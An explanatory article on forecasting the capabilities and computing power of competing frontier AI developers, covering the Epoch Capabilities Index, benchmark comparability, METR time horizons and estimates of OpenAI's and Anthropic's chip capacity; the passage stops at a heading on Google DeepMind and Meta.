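# Forecasting the AI Capabilities and Computing Power of Competing Frontier Developers

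## What is being forecast, and why developers are forecast together

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating how well future AI models will perform and how much computing power their developers will have. The forecasts cover large, general-purpose models, which only a handful of organisations train at the highest level. Forecasters use trends in test scores, chip sales and spending, and statistical relations between the computing power that goes into a model and its capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction, judges that some of these inputs carry real predictive signal, but finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell how well calibrated its methods are.

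### The developers, and who leads

A developer is an organisation that trains its own large models. For Google and Meta, this means the AI laboratory, not the whole company. Five American developers matter most: OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok), which many sources still call xAI. The developers closest behind them are mostly Chinese, including Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek.

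Comparing developers requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. These values are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

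In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places on the index. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), published by Epoch on 17 November, treats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December, lists no newer leader. Neither model met Epoch's standard for its own employees when Hong tried them on real office tasks, so leading the index means little more than being ahead of other models. The order at the top changes quickly. In September, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. More releases followed in November, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's to the 9th, OpenAI's to the 17th and Google's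 three to the 10th, 12th and 18th.

Different developers lead on other measures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a rival composite score. On Arena, where users vote blind between two answers, Gemini 4 Carbon came first in the last full week of November and no OpenAI model reached the top ten, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The leader also varies by subject within Epoch's data, where Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. A forecast of which developer will lead therefore has to specify the measure.

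### Training compute, capacity, scaling laws and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training one model. For the usual kind of language model a simple rule gives it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta disclosed 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1-405B, its largest model of 2024. Multiplying these two numbers by each other and by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

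Compute capacity is the whole stock of chips that a developer has in operation, whether they are training models, running experiments or serving users. Its unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, at roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. If all those chips could work as a single machine at 40% of peak speed (an assumption for illustration), they would complete Llama 3.1-405B's training in under seven hours. To forecast how large a developer's next model will be from its capacity, one also has to know what share of its chips it gives to a single training run, and for how long.

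A scaling law is a fitted relation between the compute used in training and a model's error or capability. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error in predicting text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the error by about 11%. Small reductions in this error have accompanied large gains on practical tests.

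Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8. The interval for the halving time is wide, from 5 to 14 months, which puts the yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3.

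### Four targets

Someone who asks how the AI race will stand next summer may mean any of four quantities, and a forecast that is accurate for one may not be accurate for another.

The simplest quantity to forecast is one developer's level at a date, meaning the score of the best model it has released by then. This level rises in steps, when a better model is released. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score was 157.7 after it released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, and 162.5 twelve days later, when it released Claude Fable 5. A forecaster who knew exactly how capable Anthropic's models would be, but got the release date wrong by two weeks, would have missed by almost five points.

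The frontier is the highest capability that any developer's released model has reached. Because it is a maximum, its expected value is usually higher than any single developer's expected score. For example, if two developers each have an equal and independent chance of scoring 164 or 168, each has an expected score of 166. But at least one of them scores 168 three times out of four, so the expected frontier is 167. If the two developers always received the same score, the expected frontier would be 166. Using a straight-line projection from data as of 1 September, Epoch projects a frontier of 169.9 on the last day of 2026, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3 for a record-setting model, but the projection does not cover which developer will release that model.

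The gap between two developers is a third target. Forecasters can often predict it more accurately than either developer's level, because anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out in the difference.

The last quantity to forecast is the probability that a named developer leads. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Between then and June 2026, thirteen models set a new high on the index. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days, about 6% of the period, so Google was far less likely to be leading on a randomly chosen date than to lead at some point. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty about who leads. When Fable 5 took the lead, its margin over GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.8 points, while Epoch's 90% interval for each model spans about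 six points. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision of the index that allows direct comparison of two models, which is necessary for estimating the probability that a developer leads.

### From points to months

A gap in index points means little to most readers. Dividing it by the pace of the frontier turns it into a lag, the time since the frontier stood where the trailing developer stands now:

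lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ frontier growth in points per year

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 7 points is six months. Applying this rate to each developer's best model in Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026 gives the following.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
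| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

These standings are from late summer. Since then, Google has released the Gemini 4 family, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each released new flagships. A three-point error in a score is within Epoch's intervals for the top models and shifts a lag by two and a half months, so the order of the middle rows is not meaningful.

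Past releases can be used to check the conversion. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August 2026 with a score of 155.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had been the first model to pass that score, exactly six months earlier, on 5 February. The conversion matches this lag well partly because the frontier has moved along a fairly straight line. At the 6 points a year that Epoch finds for models without reasoning, 7 points would have taken 14 months.

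When a follower will catch up depends on how fast both developers improve, as well as on the current lag. If the frontier improves by 14 points a year, a developer that trails by 7 points and improves at the same rate stays six months behind indefinitely. If it improves by 18 points a year instead, it catches up in 21 months.

### Splitting capability into parts

To forecast several developers at once, one needs a way to separate what they have in common from what sets them apart. The decomposition that serves for this is, in words: a model's capability equals a compute term, plus shared algorithmic progress, plus a developer effect, plus a remainder specific to the model. In symbols:

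y = β · log₁₀(C) + A(t) + d + e

Here y is the model's score and C is its training compute. The coefficient β is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the score. A(t) is the contribution of methods that all developers have by date t, d is one developer's persistent advantage or disadvantage relative to the others, and e is chance variation specific to one model. The equation is a way to divide a score into these parts, not a law of nature. The fitted values are left to the discussion of the scaling-law models that estimate them.

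Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 points. If the leading developer quadruples its training compute in a year, it gains 6 points from that, and if shared methods add another 8, the total matches the 14 points a year that Epoch observes. Many other splits would also give 14, so the trend alone does not show how much of the progress comes from chips. A second developer has half the leader's compute (3 points lower), somewhat better methods of its own (1 point higher) and a disappointing training run (2 points lower). It trails by 4 points, or about three and a half months of progress. The disappointing run should not affect its next model, but the shortage of compute will last until it gets more chips. A forecaster who extended the whole 4-point gap into the future would wrongly treat the 2 points lost to bad luck as permanent.

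### Why separate forecasts mislead

If each developer is forecast from its own trend line, the errors are not independent. The clearest example is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, DeepSeek and Google had their own by late January 2025, and Anthropic did by late February. The frontier's pace more than doubled, from 6 points a year to 14. Extending the older trend to mid-August 2026 gives a frontier of about 145, but by then all eight developers in the table were at least ten points above that. Eight separate forecasts based on the old trend would all have been too low for the same reason, and having eight of them would have been falsely reassuring.

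Methods spread because developers read one another's papers, study one another's products and hire one another's staff. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for instance, and later Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller American developer. It is hard to measure how much capability moves with people, but reasoning models spread quickly, which suggests that new methods do not stay private for long.

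Shared chip supply links the developers even more closely. Most of the leading ones depend on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs or both, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures both, so a delay there would hold back several developers in the same quarter. Total chip supply also limits how fast the developers can grow together, which separate forecasts ignore. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while compute spending has been growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI. Spending doesn't translate directly into chips, but two buyers cannot keep outgrowing the total at such rates without leaving a shrinking share for everyone else. Forecasts that each look reasonable can therefore add up to more chips than the manufacturers will ship. Similarly, when analysts estimate each company's probability of leading separately, the probabilities may not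 add up to 100%.

The common factors do not affect all developers equally. Chinese developers have less access to the best American-designed chips, and the domestic alternative is smaller. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A joint forecast therefore has to treat a shortage at Nvidia and a shortage at Huawei as separate events that can affect different developers.

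Developers also spend different amounts, though a difference in spending can matter less for capability than it first appears. If training compute followed spending, and Anthropic's spending grew fourfold in a year while OpenAI's grew threefold, the ratio of Anthropic's compute to OpenAI's would rise by a third. If each tenfold increase in compute added 10 points of capability, a figure invented for illustration, that rise would be worth 1.2 points, or roughly one month of lag, which is less than the measurement error on a single model.

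## Measuring models from different developers on one scale

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can distinguish two models only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. OpenAI's GPT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses these pairs to explain why no single test can track progress over many years. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years, and some within months.

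A benchmark starts to measure capability less precisely well before a model scores 100%. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. These figures depend on very simple assumptions, but tests generally lose precision near the top because a wide range of capabilities produces almost the same score there.

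Developers' published results are hard to compare because developers can leave out tests on which their models did badly, and may run the same test with different prompts, tools or numbers of attempts. Epoch AI therefore runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. This reduces the bias from selective reporting, but it does not help if a developer has trained its model with the tests in mind. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the lags of four and six months given earlier for Moonshot and DeepSeek are probably too short.

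### Building the index

The ECI grew out of the paper by Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind, one of the developers that the index compares, paid for the work. Its central equation gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

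If a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a model's capability is 0.5 above the benchmark's difficulty, the model's expected score is σ(2 × 0.5) = σ(1) ≈ 73%. Another 0.5 of capability raises the score to 88%, and a further 0.5 raises it only to 95%.

A model's capability C is the same on every benchmark, and a benchmark's difficulty D and slope α are the same for every model. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 2. Model A scores 73% on the old benchmark, which puts its capability 0.5 above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts it 1.0 above the old difficulty, and 27% on the new one, which puts it 0.5 below the new difficulty, so the new benchmark is 1.5 harder than the old. Model C was tested only on the new benchmark and scores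 50%, so its capability equals the new difficulty. That is 1.5 above the old difficulty and 1.0 above model A's capability.

Real scores are noisy and the slopes are unknown, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together, choosing those that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. They did not use release dates, training compute or developers' names. Because the method does not assume that capability rises steadily over time, forecasters can treat such a rise in the estimates as a finding.

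The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten changes no prediction. In the example, a slope of 0.2 and a difference of 5 still give 73%. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction either. Ho and colleagues fixed both the unit and the zero point by giving WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Those two models score 130 and 150 on the ECI, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points.

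Equal steps on this scale may not be equal steps in capability. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on how to plot AI progress, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ. This is a good objection to claims that a developer improved more this year than last, but it matters much less for lags between developers. If Meta reaches a level today that OpenAI passed six months ago, the lag is six months on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

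### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method for estimating the index, keeping the same equation. The new method starts from a broad range of possible values for each quantity and calculates from the scores how plausible each value is. It gives a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope, where the original method gave one best value for each.

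| | Ho and colleagues (2025) | ECI since 4 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of a model | One best-fitting value | Mean of a distribution |
| Uncertainty | The shift in a score that worsens the overall fit by 5% | 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile |
| Fixing the scale | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Difficulties average 0 and slopes have a geometric mean of 1; Epoch then rescales to the 130 and 150 anchors |
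| Scores needed for a model to enter | Four | Four between 10% and 90% |

The error bars in the original paper showed how sensitive the fit was to each value but didn't give probabilities. By September 2026 Epoch was already publishing 90% intervals for the index. The intervals now come from the same calculation as the scores, so under the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 90% probability that an AI model's capability lies within its interval.

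The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the typical deviation from the expected score is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level. If s is 0.1, scores typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when it is 50%, and by 6 when it is 90%. Benchmarks also differ widely in slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level sharply but does little to separate the rest.

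The calculation produces thousands of draws, each a set of plausible values for all models at once. The direct comparison of models that Barry introduced with Emilia Álvarez can use these draws. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which the first model's capability is higher.

This probability can differ substantially from what the two published intervals suggest, because scores often share errors. Two leading models take many of the same hard benchmarks, and if the index overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks, both scores are too high. Suppose two models are 2 points apart and each score has a standard error of 2 points, roughly what Epoch's September intervals imply for the top models. If the errors were independent, the higher-scoring model would have a 76% chance of really being ahead. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75,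 a figure invented for illustration, the chance would be 92%. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two developers are level.

The intervals also exclude any uncertainty about the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, because Epoch defines their scores. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. Models far from both anchors tend to have wider intervals. In the September edition, which used the same anchors, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5.

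Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version's results depend on how Epoch handles perfect scores. The noise distribution that Epoch uses cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces such scores with 99.9%. In the equation, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 99% corresponds to one 22 points above. The choice of replacement could therefore change a model's estimated capability, though the model's other scores limit the effect. The choice is likely to matter most at the frontier, because the newest and best models usually have the most scores near 100%.

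### Scores from different editions

Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in Epoch's table of 1 September 2026 and 162 in Lee's article later that month. Scores shift more over longer periods. The value Ho and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 converts to 139.8 ECI points, while Epoch listed the model at 141.8 in September 2026. At the frontier's recent pace, that two-point difference equals almost two months of lag. The same conversion for o3 gives a difference of only 0.4 points, so no single correction works for every model.

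The change of method in November makes such comparisons even riskier. The two anchor models have the same scores before and after because Epoch defines them that way, so their agreement is not evidence that 162 means the same in both editions. A forecaster who needs to combine editions can fit a line to the models that appear in both, new score = a + b × old score. If b is 1.1, a gap of 7 points in the old edition becomes 7.7 in the new one. Epoch's projection of 169.9 for the end of 2026 uses the September edition, so it needs this conversion before it can be compared with a score from the Bayesian edition.

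### Developers have different strengths

The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the index's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in actual scores on average, so the assumption is a fair approximation. However, some of the remaining errors vary systematically by developer.

On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a visual benchmark, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for visual tasks. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in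 scores. The first was close to general capability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was a mix of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics common among Claude models.

The choice of benchmarks can therefore decide which developer leads. Suppose developer X performs at a level of 166 in coding and 158 in vision, and developer Y at 160 and 164. If both subjects count equally, each developer scores 162. X leads by 3 points if coding makes up three quarters of the index, and Y leads by the same margin if vision does. Such a weighting can arise unintentionally. The index uses the average score on each benchmark, not the answers to individual questions, so splitting one coding benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Ho and colleagues think their own selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

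Epoch AI's subject indices use the same scale as its general index, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. The subject scores are noisier because they can be based on as few as two benchmarks. A developer's strength in coding tends to recur in its next model, so it belongs to the developer effect in the earlier decomposition rather than to chance. This effect differs by subject, so a forecast of who will lead in software should estimate it from software benchmarks.

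A more ambitious remedy is to score each model on several abilities. A Bayesian version of the index from August 2026 uses four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and the question answering found in older benchmarks. It predicts scores withheld from the fit much better than the one-number version. But scores existed for only 6% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. Getting one stable set required assuming, among other things, that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. This is a problem for forecasters because it builds in part of the trend they are trying to measure. The fourth ability also can't be used to rank today's leading models, because no frontier model had been tested on the benchmarks that define it.

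### The time horizon

The other common yardstick is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt them. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and reads the time horizon off the curve.

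A time horizon is much easier to interpret than an ECI score. A model with a horizon of two hours completes half of the tasks in METR's set that would take an expert two hours. The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and it explained 85% of the variation among the rest. The median for single benchmarks was 62%. According to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch did not use METR's tasks in the index at launch, so shared data do not explain the agreement.

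The fitted relation is horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), in minutes, with C on the paper's scale. For GPT-5, where C is 2.65, it gives about three hours. The horizon doubles with every increase of 0.19 in C, or 4.5 ECI points, which is close to the 5 points Epoch quotes.

In May 2026, METR cautioned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As with any benchmark, the tasks can become too easy. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a few of the longest tasks, and one more success or failure can move it by hours. Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 ECI points above GPT-5, which at 5 points per doubling implies a horizon of about 17 hours. This applies the relation well beyond the models Ho and colleagues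 fitted it to, but it suggests that the best models had reached the 16-hour limit by June 2026. Above that limit, the horizon can show that two developers are ahead of the rest, but not which of the two leads.

### An audit of the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast when AI would pass certain milestones but concluded that the public data could not support the analysis. He collected records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 models, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, to relate training compute to capability. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

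Every open-weight model in the sample had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. The missing values depend on what developers choose to disclose, so a forecaster can't treat them as random.

Costa also examined what happens when a benchmark changes. Seven models had horizons measured on both version 1.0 of METR's task set and version 1.1, which was still in use at his cutoff. On a logarithmic scale, the version 1.1 horizons rose 1.2 times as fast as the version 1.0 horizons, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If one model's horizon was four times another's on version 1.0, it would be about 5.3 times as long on version 1.1. Joining the two series end to end would therefore make progress appear to accelerate. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on only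 seven models, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

Costa's complaint about compute is sound, and it applies most to the developers that matter most here. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release closed models, so outsiders have to estimate their compute before fitting a relation between compute and capability. Costa chose the sample himself, so the exact shares could change with a different selection of models, but adding more open-weight models would not supply the missing compute data for closed frontier models.

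Costa's finding that METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%, is less informative, because that share follows largely from his choice to collect METR's results for 26 models at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. He did not test the ECI, which draws on many more sources. He cites the paper by Ho and colleagues among the better foundations for linking benchmarks, since a joint fit can give each version of a test its own difficulty and slope. He also points to simulations in which methods of this kind become unstable when the models are few or closely related. This is a real concern for the ECI, because many of its entries are closely related models from the same developer.

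A forecaster can still extrapolate ECI scores over time, because that requires only scores and release dates. The missing compute figures become a problem when the forecaster has to explain why a developer is ahead or estimate what it would gain from more chips.

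## Estimating how much computing power each developer uses

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate it from public information about electrical power, cloud bills and parent companies' chip purchases. The most detailed estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Epoch uses a short calculation to estimate each developer's capacity, gives every uncertain input a range, and runs the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The median result is the estimate, and the spread of results gives the 90% interval.

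### Chips owned, rented and used

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A count of chips by owner would therefore show almost no chips for either developer.

The same count is far too high for Google and Meta. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it rents many of its chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for search and advertising. Meta uses some of its chips to run large recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Crediting each AI laboratory with all of its parent's chips would overstate DeepMind's capacity about threefold and Meta's more than twofold, on Epoch's median estimates.

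SpaceXAI used nearly all of the chips owned by its parent, SpaceX, until May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. About 280,000 H100e of computing power passed from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, although SpaceX still owned the chips.

Epoch counts a chip as used if it is running in a data centre and available to the developer, even if it sometimes sits idle. Capacity that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for their own customers is harder to classify. Epoch includes it for Anthropic, which pays for the chips, but not for OpenAI, which does not pay for them. Including it might increase OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

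Another limitation is that H100e measures peak 8-bit arithmetic, while serving users also depends on other hardware properties, such as memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two developers with equal H100e could therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

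Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published its total power capacity over time. Its year-end figures are 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and roughly 1.9 GW for 2025, the last of them an estimate. Epoch AI uses these inputs to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

| Input | Median | 90% range | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW | OpenAI gave its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW |
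| Definition of power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 | The figure may include cooling and other building loads |
| Accuracy | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 | OpenAI's own total may be wrong |
| Equipment besides servers | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 | Networking and similar equipment also draws power |
| Delay before chips run | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters | A longer delay means fewer of the newest chips |

The first three inputs give the power available to computing equipment, about 1,950 MW. The number of chips this can run depends on their type. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after allowing for the delay.

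A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works. With the extra equipment included, a chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, such as the H100, needs about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. Epoch's model has about 1.48 Hopper chips for each Blackwell chip, so

(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090) watts ≈ 945 H100e per MW

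At 1,950 MW this comes to 1.84 million H100e. The full model also includes older, less efficient A100 chips and gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The definition of power affects the low end of the estimate most. Epoch gives a 10% chance that OpenAI reported the power of whole facilities. In that case, OpenAI's capacity would have been only a little over 1 million H100e, which Epoch considers surprisingly low.

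Cloud spending provides a separate check on the estimates from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided it by the price of renting a chip. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, within 6% of the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 estimated from power, though the intervals overlap widely.

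Epoch prefers the power figures because they describe capacity on a particular date, while yearly spending has to be converted into a year-end rate. That seems right, but the two methods can give different growth estimates even when they agree on the latest level. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5 times by the power method and 3.2 times by the spending method.

### Anthropic: a cloud bill and a rival's memo

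Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024 is the simplest estimate of the set. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which is 2.72 times as much. If spending rose at a constant exponential rate across both years, the annual rate at the boundary between them was

$2.5 billion × ln(2.72) ÷ (1 − 1/2.72) ≈ $4.0 billion

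Epoch AI thinks the growth probably came somewhat later in 2025, and so uses $3.58 billion. It puts the price at $1.95 per H100e-hour, a little below the market rate for H100s, because Anthropic signs long contracts and uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000, mostly because of doubt about the price and the year-end rate of spending.

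For the end of 2025, Epoch relied on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, and it was estimating another company's capacity. Epoch still used the memo because Anthropic had published no power figure, and the yearly bill would be a poor guide to December capacity if spending had risen steeply late in the year. To allow for error, Epoch widened the range to 1.0–1.9 GW.

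About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver 754 H100e per MW, compared with roughly 977 for the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The average across the fleet is 865 H100e per MW. Multiplying this by Epoch's median power estimate of 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e.

By the memo's power figures, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but by the cloud bills it spent 42% as much in 2025. Anthropic's growth late in the year would explain part of the difference, and figures from its prospectus, published in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing, support that explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives compute and infrastructure spending of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, and Sacra, an investor research site, gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months. If the reported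 $6.8 billion for the year is right, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, more than in the first half.

The same figures allow a rough estimate that does not use the memo. Tom's Hardware's numbers imply spending of about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Averaging that quarter with the previous one gives an annual rate of $11.6 billion. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch assumes for Meta's rented chips at that time, this would pay for about 990,000 H100e. The true number could be higher, since Trainium chips are cheap, or lower, since the bill covers more than chips. The estimate falls within Epoch's interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million, so the memo was probably roughly accurate.

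Data centers also provide evidence of a developer's computing power. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

### Google DeepMind and Meta: a share of the parent's chips

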